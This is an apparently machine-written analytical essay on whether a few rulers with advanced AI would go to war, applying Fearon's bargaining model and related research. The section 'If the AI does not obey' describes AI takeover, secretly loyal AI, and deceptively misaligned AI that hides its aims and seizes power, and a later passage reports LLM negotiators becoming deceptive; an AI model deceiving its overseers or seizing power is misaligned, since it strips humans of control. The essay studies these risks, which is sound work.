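# The risk of destructive war among a few rulers with advanced AI

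## Several rulers with advanced AI, and the question of war between them

Advanced AI could put most of the world's economic output and armed force under the control of a few rulers. A ruler here is a person, government, company or close group that commands its own advanced AI and the force it provides. Rulers are rivals when they answer to no common authority, such as a court or police force, that could settle a quarrel between them. People disagree about whether the long-term future would go better with one ruler or with several, and the answer depends partly on whether rivals would fight and how much they would destroy if they did.

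A single ruler would have no rival to fight, but everything would then depend on one set of values that no equal could challenge. Several rulers can hold different values, and can trade and argue with each other, but they can also go to war. How much their values differ depends on who they are. *The value of moral diversity*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, models the gains from having more people in power. It assumes that these people differ as much as two randomly selected living humans. The essay calls this a major limitation, since a small group that seizes power may well be close-knit and of similar background, as the employees of one AI company would be.

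We can compare having one ruler with having several by future value, which is how good the whole long-term future is as a share of the best that could be achieved. Suppose, with invented figures, that one ruler would certainly reach 40%, several rulers at peace would reach 60%, and a war among them would leave 10%. The expected future value of several rulers is the average of the peace and war outcomes, weighted by their chances. If the chance of war is 20%, this is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%, so several rulers are the better bet despite the danger of war. If the chance of war is 50%, it is 35%, and one ruler is better. The comparison therefore depends on how likely war is, how much value would survive it, and how much better several rulers at peace would be than one ruler.

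The measure depends on a view of what is good. The moral diversity essay uses the moral view that its author would endorse on reflection, and assumes that this view is linear, meaning that twice the resources can hold twice the value. On a linear view, most of what is at stake lies far from Earth. Someone who thinks that a flourishing Earth already captures most of what matters would put very different numbers into the same sum.

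### How AI could concentrate power

Past rulers needed soldiers who would fire, officials who would carry out orders, and workers who would produce supplies for both. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators depend on others in this way, and argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove that dependence. The report considers AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack, and that can also control robots able to replace soldiers and manual labourers.

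Soldiers' reluctance to follow illegal orders has been one of the main checks on power. An autonomous military force that takes orders from one person lacks that reluctance unless its designers build it in. A would-be ruler also would not need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

Workers lose their power over a ruler in much the same way, because a general strike would achieve little against a ruler whose workforce is AI systems and robots. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a human-level system, if such systems used computation as efficiently as the brain does. Each copy would work about five times a person's hours, so together they would match the labour of 5 to 50 billion people. For physical work, Forethought cites a rough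 estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 with mass production.

The same reasoning applies to taxpayers. Kings who wanted money for a war often had to bargain with the people who could supply it, but a ruler whose own machines produce the weapons and fuel does not have to. This removes some familiar restraints on war, including draft resistance and an exhausted treasury, though the ruler can still lose the machines, territory and his or her own life.

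AI research concentrates power in a different way. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, the project with the best systems can improve them fastest, and the first project to reach that point might leave its competitors far behind. Forethought adds that rising development costs shut out all but the largest organisations, and that governments may merge projects for security. Within a project, automation removes the reason to give many employees access to the strongest systems, so a few executives or officials could control the entire AI workforce.

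In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). People still direct the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks of a few days, while humans set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

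### One ruler or several

None of these systems is a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including research and strategy. If superintelligence arrives, the number of rulers will depend largely on whether the first to command it can turn a lead in AI into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. An online reference entry, *Decisive strategic advantage*, notes that the size of the lead required depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

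A ruler may be able to ruin a rival without being able to govern it. As long as this is true of at least two rulers, more than one ruler remains and war between them is possible.

Nuclear weapons are the standard example. A state has second-strike capability if it can retaliate with devastating force after absorbing an attack, for instance because its missile submarines are hidden at sea. A rival with a better army, a richer economy and better AI may still be unable to dictate terms to it. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on how the transition to superintelligence might end, describes how this protection could fail if the technological gap between nations grew until one of them could disable the others' militaries, including their nuclear arsenals, with minimal retaliation. The essay also considers it implausible that several groups would each have a decisive strategic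 advantage at different times without using it to entrench themselves. If this is right, the first ruler to gain such a lead will probably use it to prevent rivals from ever catching up.

But a lead in AI is not the same as a lead in power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds that neither the United States nor China would automatically gain geopolitical dominance by building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. The state would have to apply AGI to particular valuable tasks, at a cost that compares well with other ways of doing them, and this might sometimes fail. AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence, so the finding does not rule out a decisive advantage later. Still, it gives some reason to expect a period in which one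 side is ahead in AI and the other can hurt it.

### Three cases

The danger of war depends on who the rulers are and what they can do to each other. Three cases cover many of the possibilities.

In the two-state case, two nuclear-armed states, most obviously the United States and China, run rival AI projects. CNAS divides their rivalry into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. CNAS warns that if AGI arrives gradually and its arrival can't be observed, the phases might blur together and neither government could be sure which one it was in. Each ruler starts with nuclear forces, long practice in deterrence, and diplomats who know their counterparts, advantages that other rulers would lack. In May 2026 the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Both governments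 still depend on large numbers of people, at least at the start.

The five-faction case is further off. In it, about five factions each control an automated economy that can feed, repair and arm itself. The number is only illustrative, and the factions might be companies, governments or groups that have broken away from either. Forethought's coup report describes one way this could come about, in which company executives or senior officials use AI to seize power even where several AI companies have similar capabilities. With five factions instead of two, there are ten pairs that could go to war rather than one, and three factions can combine against the other two. The factions might share a territory or a power grid. They might also have no nuclear weapons, no settled borders and no history of dealing with one another, so that nobody knows which of them could survive a first strike.

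In the space case, the rulers have begun to divide resources beyond Earth. The moral diversity essay imagines an auction in which rulers with modest wants bid up the price of the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, while more distant resources go cheaply to the few who care about them. A war at this stage could put at risk nearly everything that a linear view counts as valuable. Rivals would also be hard to watch, because news travels no faster than light and a fleet may be years away from the nearest observer. The essay considers whether one ruler could wreck the future for all, perhaps by starting a wasteful race to grab territory or by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy the universe. It treats this as rather unlikely. In the most plausible version, a ruler acts in secret after the rulers have spread out, but the others would probably see that danger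 coming and demand verifiable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system. This safeguard works only if the rulers agree on it while they are still close together.

### War and the other dangers of advanced AI

War between rulers means they deliberately use force against each other on a large scale, whether with missiles, drones or cyberattacks. Writers on AI rivalry often discuss it together with other dangers. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would heighten the risks of great-power conflict, loss of control of the AI systems, and the undermining of liberal democracy. These risks have different remedies, and having more rulers affects them differently.

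In an AI takeover, the AI systems themselves seize power and every human ruler loses. In an accident, nobody chooses to fight. An engineered pathogen that escapes from a laboratory could kill as many people as a war, and this could happen under one careful ruler as well as under five careless ones. An accident is harder to distinguish from war when a weapon misfires and a rival mistakes it for an attack. If the rival shoots back, the result is a war, because the rival has chosen to fight.

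Repression is violence by a ruler against subjects who have no comparable force of their own, and it does not require a rival. Five rulers could be at peace with one another while each tyrannised the people under its control, and a single ruler could do the same to its subjects with no outside power to object. The absence of war is therefore weak evidence that the future is good, which is why the single ruler in the example above got 40% and not 100%. A coup is a borderline case. It is usually how somebody becomes a ruler, but if two contenders each end up commanding part of an automated army, they are rivals and their fight is a war.

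These dangers also make each other more likely. Forethought expects that war, or just the threat of it, would push militaries to deploy autonomous weapons hastily, with command structures that give too much weight to one person's orders. A war scare could therefore lead to a coup even if the two states never fought.

### If the AI does not obey

The question of war between rulers is clearest if each ruler's AI obeys that ruler, because the rulers then choose between peace and war, and we can ask what they would gain from each. But obedience is a large assumption. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, in which humanity is destroyed or disempowered, at about 58%, mostly meaning an AI takeover while nations compete or fail to coordinate. It gives about 17% to a future dominated by one nation and 25% to one with several powers. It considers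 several powers more likely mainly because a bid for sole dominance requires speed and secrecy, which leave little room for safety work. These are one person's estimates, with no detailed model behind them, but on these numbers, assuming obedience excludes outcomes with a combined probability of more than half.

A ruler's AI might secretly obey someone else. Forethought describes secret loyalties, in which a developer builds systems that appear to serve an institution but in fact serve the developer. A ruler with such an army might sign a peace agreement without having the power to keep it. Or the AI might have aims of its own, which would make it another party to the conflict, and a war between rulers may be its best opportunity to pursue them. Forethought argues that a coup relying on deceptively misaligned AI, which hides aims its makers did not intend, might well succeed until the AI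 seizes power itself. The victor in a war could lose power in the same way.

The number of rulers also affects the risk of an AI revolt, though it is hard to say in which direction. Suppose each ruler's AI has a 10% chance of turning on its owner, independently of the rest. The chance of at least one revolt is then 10% with one ruler and about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) with five. But a revolt against a sole ruler meets no opposition, while if one of five rulers faces a revolt, the other four probably still have obedient AI workforces and every reason to use them to suppress it. This comparison depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which may not hold because rivals copy each other's methods and steal each other's models. If all five run descendants of the same system, a flaw in one is likely to be a flaw in all.

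## Why rivals fight when a deal would leave both better off

Suppose each ruler's AI does obey, and two rulers want the same territory, computing power or share of outer space. Both still have a reason to avoid war, because it would destroy people, machines and land that the winner would rather have kept. If both could foresee how the war was likely to end, they could agree on something close to that outcome without fighting. The central puzzle about war, according to Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is why leaders who know that fighting is destructive fail to find a settlement that they would all prefer.

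Several familiar explanations of war don't explain why rivals fail to make a deal. Rivals have no common authority to stop them from fighting, but this explains only why they can fight. Each side may expect to gain more from war than it loses, but a deal could still give both sides even more. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, add that most pairs of states do not go to war with each other, including some with real conflicts of interest. So rulers with advanced AI would not necessarily go to war, even if they had much to quarrel about.

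### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model, two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting also means that A loses cA and B loses cB, measured in the same units as the prize. On average, war is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B.

Now suppose they agree that A gets a share x and B gets the rest. A prefers this to war if x is more than p − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − cB, that is, if x is less than p + cB. Every split that gives A between p − cA and p + cB is therefore better for both sides than fighting. This is the bargaining range, and its width, cA + cB, equals what the war would waste.

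Suppose rulers A and B are disputing something worth 1 to each of them. A has a 70% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8. If A holds only 0.5, it would rather fight than accept that. But if B hands over another 0.15, A has 0.65 and B has 0.35, and both get more than they expect from war. A gets a larger share because it is stronger, but neither side has a reason to fight.

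If war costs each side only 0.01, the range shrinks to between 0.69 and 0.71. A split of 70 to 30 is still better for both than war, so a narrow range does not cause war by itself, but it leaves very little room for error. Suppose A wrongly believes that its chance of winning is 75%, while B correctly puts it at 70%. With costs of 0.1, A insists on at least 0.65 and B will concede up to 0.8, so they can still agree. With costs of 0.01, A insists on at least 0.74 and B will concede no more than 0.71, so no split satisfies both.

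Fearon measures the costs of war, cA and cB, relative to what the sides could win. If two states have little to gain from beating each other, these costs are large even when the war would do little damage. With advanced AI, the possible gains may be so great that the costs are small even when the war would do a lot of damage. Losing a tenth of an economy is a large loss compared with the value of a border province, but a small one compared with a permanent share of the galaxy. A ruler with the linear values described earlier could therefore see only a narrow bargaining range, even if most people would consider the war a catastrophe, unless the war also threatened to destroy the larger prize.

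### What can prevent a deal

Fearon considers three obstacles that could stop rational leaders from reaching a deal inside the range. One is private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or resolve that the other cannot observe. In his example, two sides bargain over $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for all of it. If each is sure it would win, each values war at $80 and will accept nothing less, so they would need $160 to settle. They could in principle correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but each has an incentive to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, so neither has much reason to believe the other. A side that doesn't know its rival's strength may also gamble on a low offer that the rival could refuse.

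Another obstacle is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but one would later gain by breaking it and nothing could stop it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Dealing with each other repeatedly does not help, because whoever gets shot cannot retaliate later. The same problem arises when one side is about to become much stronger and will then want better terms than it agreed to.

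The third is a prize that the sides can't divide, such as a throne.

The obstacle that prevents a deal also affects how long a war is likely to last. Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, point out that fighting reveals who is stronger, so a war that began because of private information can end once both sides have learned enough to settle. If the sides cannot trust any agreement, they may fight until one of them wins or the costs become overwhelming. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses long wars as evidence that private information does not fully explain why rivals fight. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually knew a lot about each other's capabilities and resolve.

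### A prize that cannot be divided

Fearon doubted that indivisible prizes explain many wars. A side that gives up the disputed object can receive money or a concession on something else, as France did when it sold Louisiana to the United States. Leaders can also take turns holding the object or draw lots for it. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to divide construction contracts and avoid wars with each other.

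Powell adds that war over an indivisible object is already a kind of lottery, in which each side has some chance of getting the object and both suffer losses from fighting. If they drew lots with the same odds instead, they would avoid those losses, so there is always an arrangement that both prefer to war, even if they cannot divide the object. In the earlier example, war is worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, while drawing lots with a 70% chance of A winning is worth 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B.

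Whoever loses the draw has a reason to break the agreement. The loser gets nothing by keeping its word, while by going to war A can expect 0.6 and B can expect 0.2. Powell compares this to companies that choose arbitration because a court case would be expensive. Arbitration is only useful if the loser cannot ignore the ruling and go to court anyway. Powell concludes that an indivisible prize is really a case of the commitment problem.

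His argument assumes that people care about their chances of getting the object and not about how it is awarded. This may be false of a holy site, if believers would consider it a betrayal to stake the site on a draw but an honour to die defending it. Lake and Wan mention religious and nationalist attachments to territory as possible cases of real indivisibility. But Fearon notes that princes often bought, sold and partitioned land before the age of nationalism, so something other than the land itself has made it hard to divide.

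Two rulers cannot both have sole control of the first superintelligence, but they could run it together, or one could run it and share what it produces. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that a state could accept a rival's superintelligence if the rival could guarantee that it would share the resulting wealth and not trample other countries. This deal would be very attractive compared with a nuclear war. But the rival may gain a decisive strategic advantage, and nobody could then hold it to its promises. The essay puts the chance of such an advantage at more than 50% if one country develops superintelligence alone.

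Drawing lots for sole control would fail earlier, because the loser would have to stand by while the winner built the system, even though the loser could still attack. Whether the rulers agree to share superintelligence or draw lots for it, the obstacle is that one of them would have good reason to break the agreement. Powell's argument applies well here, and it suggests that rulers who fear a war over superintelligence should worry less about how to divide it than about how to enforce the division.

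Fearon describes a similar problem with territory that makes its owner stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use them to press for more, and their refusal led to a war that both sides clearly wished to avoid. Fearon adds that such wars are only possible if even the smallest possible transfer would greatly change each side's chances of victory. Rulers might avoid the problem if they could share access to a superintelligence in small steps that each barely changed the military balance, but they could not if one breakthrough decided everything.

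### What the model assumes

The simple version of the model assumes that both sides are risk-neutral, meaning they value a guaranteed half of the prize the same as an even chance of all or nothing. Most people would prefer the guaranteed half, which makes peace easier. Suppose each side values a share at its square root, so that the first part of the prize matters most, and keep p = 0.7 and costs of 0.1. A now accepts any share above 0.36, whose square root is 0.6, and B accepts any split that gives A less than 0.96. Rulers who mainly want safety and comfort would have a much wider range of acceptable deals, like this one. Rulers who want as many galaxies as possible would be closer to risk-neutral.

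A ruler who loves risk is harder to satisfy with a share of the prize. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning the whole prize, war costs each side 0.1, and each values a share at its square, so that the whole is worth 1. War is then worth 0.4 to each, and each needs a share of about 0.63 to match it, so no split can satisfy both. Powell observes that drawing lots for the whole prize still works in principle, since an even chance of everything is worth 0.5 to each, but it brings back the problem that the loser may not accept the result. Fearon doubts that many leaders have had such preferences, with Hitler as a possible exception.

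The model also assumes that leaders are rational, though Fearon admits that irrationality matters. If leaders reasoned as the model assumes, they would sometimes conclude from a rival's firmness that the rival was stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in an international crisis, and he suspected that limits on leaders' reasoning might cause more disagreements about military strength than secret information does. Advanced AI could give rulers better advice, but that might not be enough, because a ruler who understands why peace is better for both sides may still be unable to trust the other. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) argues that even highly capable AI systems might not avoid conflicts that were harmful by their own standards.

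A third assumption is that there are only two sides. In their survey, Jackson and Morelli consider three equally strong countries, any two of which could easily defeat the third. Under any agreement, at least one country holds a third or more of the total. The other two would gain by refusing to sign, defeating that country and splitting the total, which would leave each with almost half. No agreement is safe from this, even if everyone is fully informed, the prize is divisible and treaties are enforceable. An ally might hesitate for fear of being the next target, so war isn't inevitable. Still, if five factions share a continent, war may break out even when every pair has a deal that both prefer to fighting.

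The final assumption is that each side is a single decision-maker. Real governments contain many people with different aims, and a cabinet can reject a deal it accepted the day before. A lone ruler with an obedient AI workforce would fit this assumption better than most states in history.

### Rulers who gain while others pay

But in a state with a single decision-maker, the person who decides may not bear the losses from a war. Fearon deliberately set this case aside, although he believed it was very important in practice. In their 2007 paper *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli define a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the country's gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country stands to lose. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs gains and losses as the whole country would, and one with a higher bias gives too much weight to the gains.

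In one example, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each country 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. On average, a country gains 20 from the chance of victory, loses 20 from the chance of defeat and spends 10 on fighting, so war leaves it 10 worse off. But a leader with a bias of 3 weighs gains three times as heavily as losses, so he counts the 20 as 60 and sees war as a gain of 30. Any bias above 1.5 makes war attractive to the leader.

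Two unbiased leaders never fight if one can pay the other for peace and the one who is paid can commit to it. If only one leader has a bias of 3, the other country can still buy peace for 10, the most an unbiased leader would pay. If both have a bias of 3, each expects to profit from war and no payment can prevent it, even though they agree about the odds and could enforce a treaty. Citizens may still have a reason to choose a biased leader, because a leader who is eager to fight can extract payments from a peaceful neighbour. But if the neighbour has also chosen a biased leader, the result can be war.

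The effect of automated armies on this ratio, and so on the danger of war, depends on who owns the economy. A president or general might command an automated army in a country where most of the wealth belongs to other people. Victory would bring the leader power and prestige, while taxpayers would bear most of the material losses. Few soldiers would die, so there would be few bereaved families to vote or protest against the leader. Automation would therefore reduce the leader's share of the losses and increase the bias. The change could be especially large in a democracy, where a leader who expects to lose office after a defeat may start with a bias below 1.

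By contrast, a ruler who owned the whole automated economy would keep everything the army captured and lose everything the enemy destroyed, so with respect to property the bias would be close to 1. Two such owners would have good reason to bargain, but neither would have to count the deaths of subjects as a cost unless they cared about them. Suppose that the cost of 0.1 in the first example consisted of 0.09 for deaths, unrest and danger to the ruler, and 0.01 for lost machines. If automation and a deep bunker remove the 0.09, the bargaining range shrinks from 0.6–0.8 to 0.69–0.71. Clifton and colleagues similarly point out that a conflict that is costly to us might not be costly to AI systems.

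On this reasoning, leaders' bias is probably worst in a transitional period, when they already have automated forces but still fight with other people's wealth. The two-state case may begin this way. Once the rulers own everything, their bias falls, but the range of deals both would accept can still be very narrow, and harm to everyone else has little influence on whether they fight.

### Glory, revenge and wanting everything

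Some people want things from war other than a share of the prize, such as glory. Fearon notes that war would not be wasteful in his sense if states enjoyed fighting for its own sake. Suppose again that A has a 70% chance of winning and that B would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself, but that A would enjoy the glory enough to gain 0.05 from fighting, even after subtracting its losses. A then demands at least 0.75, and B will concede up to 0.8, so a deal is still possible. If A's net gain from fighting is 0.15, it demands at least 0.85 and there is no deal. Drawing lots doesn't help, because it brings no glory, so this is a real exception to Powell's claim that both sides always prefer some agreement to war.

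Rivalry for supremacy can have a similar effect. Suppose each ruler cares only about how far ahead of the other they are. A 70–30 split puts A ahead by 0.4. War is worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B. Fighting reduces both values equally, so A's average lead is still 0.4. Any gain in one ruler's lead is an equal loss for the other, so no division can leave both better off than war would.

Jackson and Morelli's survey distinguishes revenge taken in anger from a policy of retaliation, which can help keep the peace by making attacks unprofitable. They think wars driven by anger alone are rare, and cite the Trojan War, as the *Iliad* describes it, as an example. They also argue that a leader who chooses among aims can bargain, even if some of those aims are religious, but that one who claims only to carry out the orders of a higher being cannot. Yet the Thirty Years' War, for all its religious hatred,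 ended in 1648 with a complicated settlement that the factions could accept.

Hitler is the hardest case. The survey argues that the Munich Agreement of 1938 failed because he could not credibly commit to it, and that it would have failed for the same reason even if he had been neither racist nor insane. Powell puts more weight on how much Hitler wanted. As the British government learned more about his aims, it became more confident that he wanted more than it was willing to give. The two explanations are compatible, because a concession is especially dangerous when the other side wants much more and can use the concession to get it.

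A ruler who wants a lot, and values each additional galaxy equally, would still prefer a guaranteed 70% of them to a war worth 60%. But if a ruler values total control at 1 and anything less at 0, even a 99% share is worthless. This makes the prize indivisible. In theory, Powell's draw would still be better for such a ruler than war, but a rival would be foolish to rely on a fanatic to surrender after losing the draw. A fanatic who was also certain of victory would have no reason to agree to the draw at all.

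### When AI is one of the sides

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to a war between humanity and AI systems that have conflicting goals, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as people. He leaves out much more powerful systems, since humans don't bargain with the ants they step on. In his version, war destroys a fraction d of the prize, so it is worth p(1 − d) to side A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to side B. If the odds are even and war destroys 20%, each is worth 0.4, and A's share in a deal can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. (Goldstein gives the upper limit of the range as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is the smallest share that B would accept. The most that A can get is 1 minus that amount.)

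Goldstein argues that humans and AI systems would find it unusually hard to agree on who would win a war between them, because AI capabilities are difficult to measure and no such war has happened. Much of this also applies to human rulers whose strength depends on AI, because a ruler cannot convert a rival's test scores into a chance of victory, and automated weapons may have no record in battle. Goldstein's other reasons for disagreement apply less well to human rulers. He expects AI systems to analyse evidence differently from humans, and many humans to assume that AI systems could only be docile slaves. Two human rulers would at least recognise each other as opponents, and might use similar AI systems to estimate the odds.

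Goldstein also expects AI to gain power quickly, which would make humans doubt that it would stick to any bargain. It is less clear how power would shift between human rulers, because both sides' AI would be improving. The balance may hardly change if they improve at the same rate, but it could change as abruptly as Goldstein fears if one side has a breakthrough.

The last cause Goldstein discusses is a lack of focal points. These are obvious stopping places, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, that help enemies keep a war limited without a formal agreement. In his example, limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and total war 0.1. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the other will. This is a coordination problem, because neither side would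 gain by breaking an agreement to hold back, though Goldstein calls it a commitment problem. Fearon thinks a few states could easily solve coordination problems by talking to each other.

Human rulers are better placed than AI systems to agree on limits to a war. They have bodies, cities and borders, and they know many of the same precedents, whereas AI systems might have no civilians or territory to spare in return. But some of these shared grounds for restraint could disappear. Two automated armies would take few prisoners, important data centres may be in the middle of cities, and coastlines do not confine cyberattacks. A ruler who doesn't care about the people in their own cities also has less reason to spare the enemy's.

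Goldstein sets aside the motives of particular leaders because they are hard to predict. This is reasonable when asking whether AI and humanity would fight even if both played their best strategies. But it leaves out too much when the rulers are a few humans, because one ruler's desire for glory, or indifference to other people's losses, could be enough to leave no deal that both sides prefer to war.

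## Hidden capabilities and misjudged strength

Even rulers who want only a share of the prize, and who bear their own losses, may fight if one of them does not know how strong the other is. In Fearon's $100 example, both sides were too confident. But war can also break out when nobody has made a mistake, because a ruler who is unsure of a rival's strength may do best, on average, by making an offer that a strong rival would refuse.

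### The gamble on a low offer

Suppose A offers B a share of a prize worth 1. B accepts if the share is at least as good as war and fights otherwise. B knows whether it is weak or strong, while A knows only that B has a 25% chance of being strong. A would win a war with probability 0.7 against a weak B and 0.4 against a strong one, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whether or not it wins. War is therefore worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to a weak B and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to a strong one.

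If A offers 0.5, B accepts whether it is weak or strong, and A keeps 0.5. If A offers 0.2, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.8, but a strong B fights, and the war is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to A. The low offer gives A an average of 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.675, so A does better by making it and accepting a 25% chance of war. The lecture notes *The Causes of War* list this as the risk-return trade-off. Economists also call it screening, because B's answer reveals whether B is weak or strong.

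If q is the chance that B is strong, the low offer gives A 0.8 − 0.5q on average. This is more than 0.5 when q is below 60%, so A may risk the low offer even when B is probably strong. If war reduced each side's payoff by only 0.01, A would take that risk whenever q was below about 94%. Automated armies could therefore make this kind of war more likely if they meant the rulers lost less by fighting.

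A strong B would like to tell A the truth, because both would be better off with a split that gave B between 0.5 and 0.7 than with a war. But a weak B would also gain by claiming to be strong, since it would get 0.5 instead of 0.2 if A believed it. A false claim carries no penalty, so B claims to be strong in either case and A learns nothing from the claim. Bluffs can also go beyond words, as when the Soviet Union reportedly flew the same planes over a military parade more than once to make its air force look bigger.

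A's estimate of 25% is correct in this example, but A still cannot tell whether the low offer will lead to war. *War Is in the Error Term*, an article on Fearon's theory, concludes that if uncertainty causes wars, explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. We can still ask what makes such wars more or less frequent.

A neutral mediator, perhaps an AI system that both rulers trusted with their secrets, could not always prevent these wars without a way to check what the rulers reported. Suppose each ruler is equally likely to be weak or strong, a strong ruler beats a weak one 90% of the time, and equals have an even chance. A strong ruler then expects to win 70% of the time. If war does each side damage worth 0.1 of what is at stake, a strong ruler will refuse mediation unless it expects a share of at least 0.6. If the mediator gave less to rulers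 who reported that they were weak, weak rulers would claim to be strong. To prevent every war, the mediator would therefore have to give each ruler at least 0.6 on average, or 1.2 in total, when there is only 1 to share. An even split would always work if war did each side damage worth 0.2 or more. With less damage than that, no procedure can guarantee peace without such checks.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a similar result about trade in 1983. When buyer and seller both have private information, no procedure that gives them reason to take part and be honest can guarantee that every worthwhile sale happens. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) applies this result to AI negotiators and also finds that training language models to get the best deal for themselves made them deceptive. Rulers who let such systems negotiate for them would have no more reason to believe each other than they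 did before.

### What a rival can and cannot see

Satellites can photograph data centres, and analysts can estimate their computing capacity, but this doesn't reveal which algorithms the computers are running or how capable an unreleased model is. Two rulers with identical data centres could therefore differ greatly in strength. A spy inside a rival's leading project could reveal some of what is hidden, but a ruler can't count on having one.

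Sarah Kreps contrasts AI with nuclear forces in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), an essay collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues from the policy research organisation RAND. Outsiders can count missiles, but they cannot easily see progress in AI, which lies largely in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. A ruler who is behind can therefore bluff, while one who is ahead may prefer to look ordinary so that rivals do not copy the leader's methods or attack before the lead grows.

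Cyber weapons are especially hard to reveal without losing their advantage. They often exploit a flaw that the defender does not know about, so a ruler who demonstrates one may show the rival what to repair. Suppose the strong B in the first example owes its strength to such a weapon. If B proves this and A repairs the flaw, B becomes weak and gets 0.2, but if B keeps the secret and fights, it gets 0.5. B therefore keeps the secret, and A makes the low offer. B could demonstrate an old weapon that it no longer needs, but a weak B may have one too, so this would not prove that B is strong.

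B's reluctance to prove its strength depends partly on who benefits from avoiding war. In the example, A makes the only offer and keeps everything that peace saves, so B won't give up any strength to prove the rest. If the two sides shared the savings equally, a strong B that proved its strength without losing any of it would get 0.6. It would then be willing to give up as much as 10 percentage points of its chance of winning to prove the rest. States also have less need to hide weapons that still work after a rival has seen them. For example, a state can show that it has missile submarines without revealing where they are.

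### Inspections also help the inspector

Rulers could make their weapons programmes visible by letting each other's inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why fear of cheating so often prevents a deal when states have this option. They argue that the inspections needed to catch cheating may also reveal where the inspected state's bases are, how good its forces are and how to attack them. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

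In their model, B can arm in secret, and A can respond with war or by arming itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that a secret programme reduces B's payoff by 0.1 and has a 20% chance of succeeding within a year. Relative to what B would get if the deal collapsed, the deal is worth 1 to B and a successful programme is worth 4. Ignoring the effect of delay, B's expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 4 − 0.1 = 0.7, before counting the possible loss of the deal. B loses the deal if the programme succeeds, or if it fails and A detects it. If A detects a failed programme with probability t, the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.8t. This loss must be at least 0.7 to deter B, so inspections must detect at least 62.5% of failed programmes.

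Now suppose that any inspections good enough to detect more than half of failed programmes would also reveal so much that A would rather attack than keep the deal. No level of inspection would then satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman show that without this danger a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could allow more inspection.

Iraq, one of their cases, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, and this failure contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not their armies or air forces. Broader limits would have required inspections, which Britain resisted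 because they might have exposed its military weaknesses.

Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, which are large and look nothing like civilian ships. AI is hard to limit for much the same reason. In the RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI's civilian and military uses are so closely integrated, and often so alike, that monitoring an agreement would expose both military and economic secrets. An inspector who can examine a model closely enough to learn what it can do may also learn how to copy it or exploit its flaws.

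The trade-off is worse when a ruler keeps many secrets in the same place. Coe and Vaynman note that inspections are safer for a state with a free press and civilian-owned sites, because outsiders already know a lot about it. At the other extreme, one of the five factions might use the same data centres to run its factories, army and police. It might then have to expose all three to let a rival check any one of them.

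### Whether AI could reduce misjudgement

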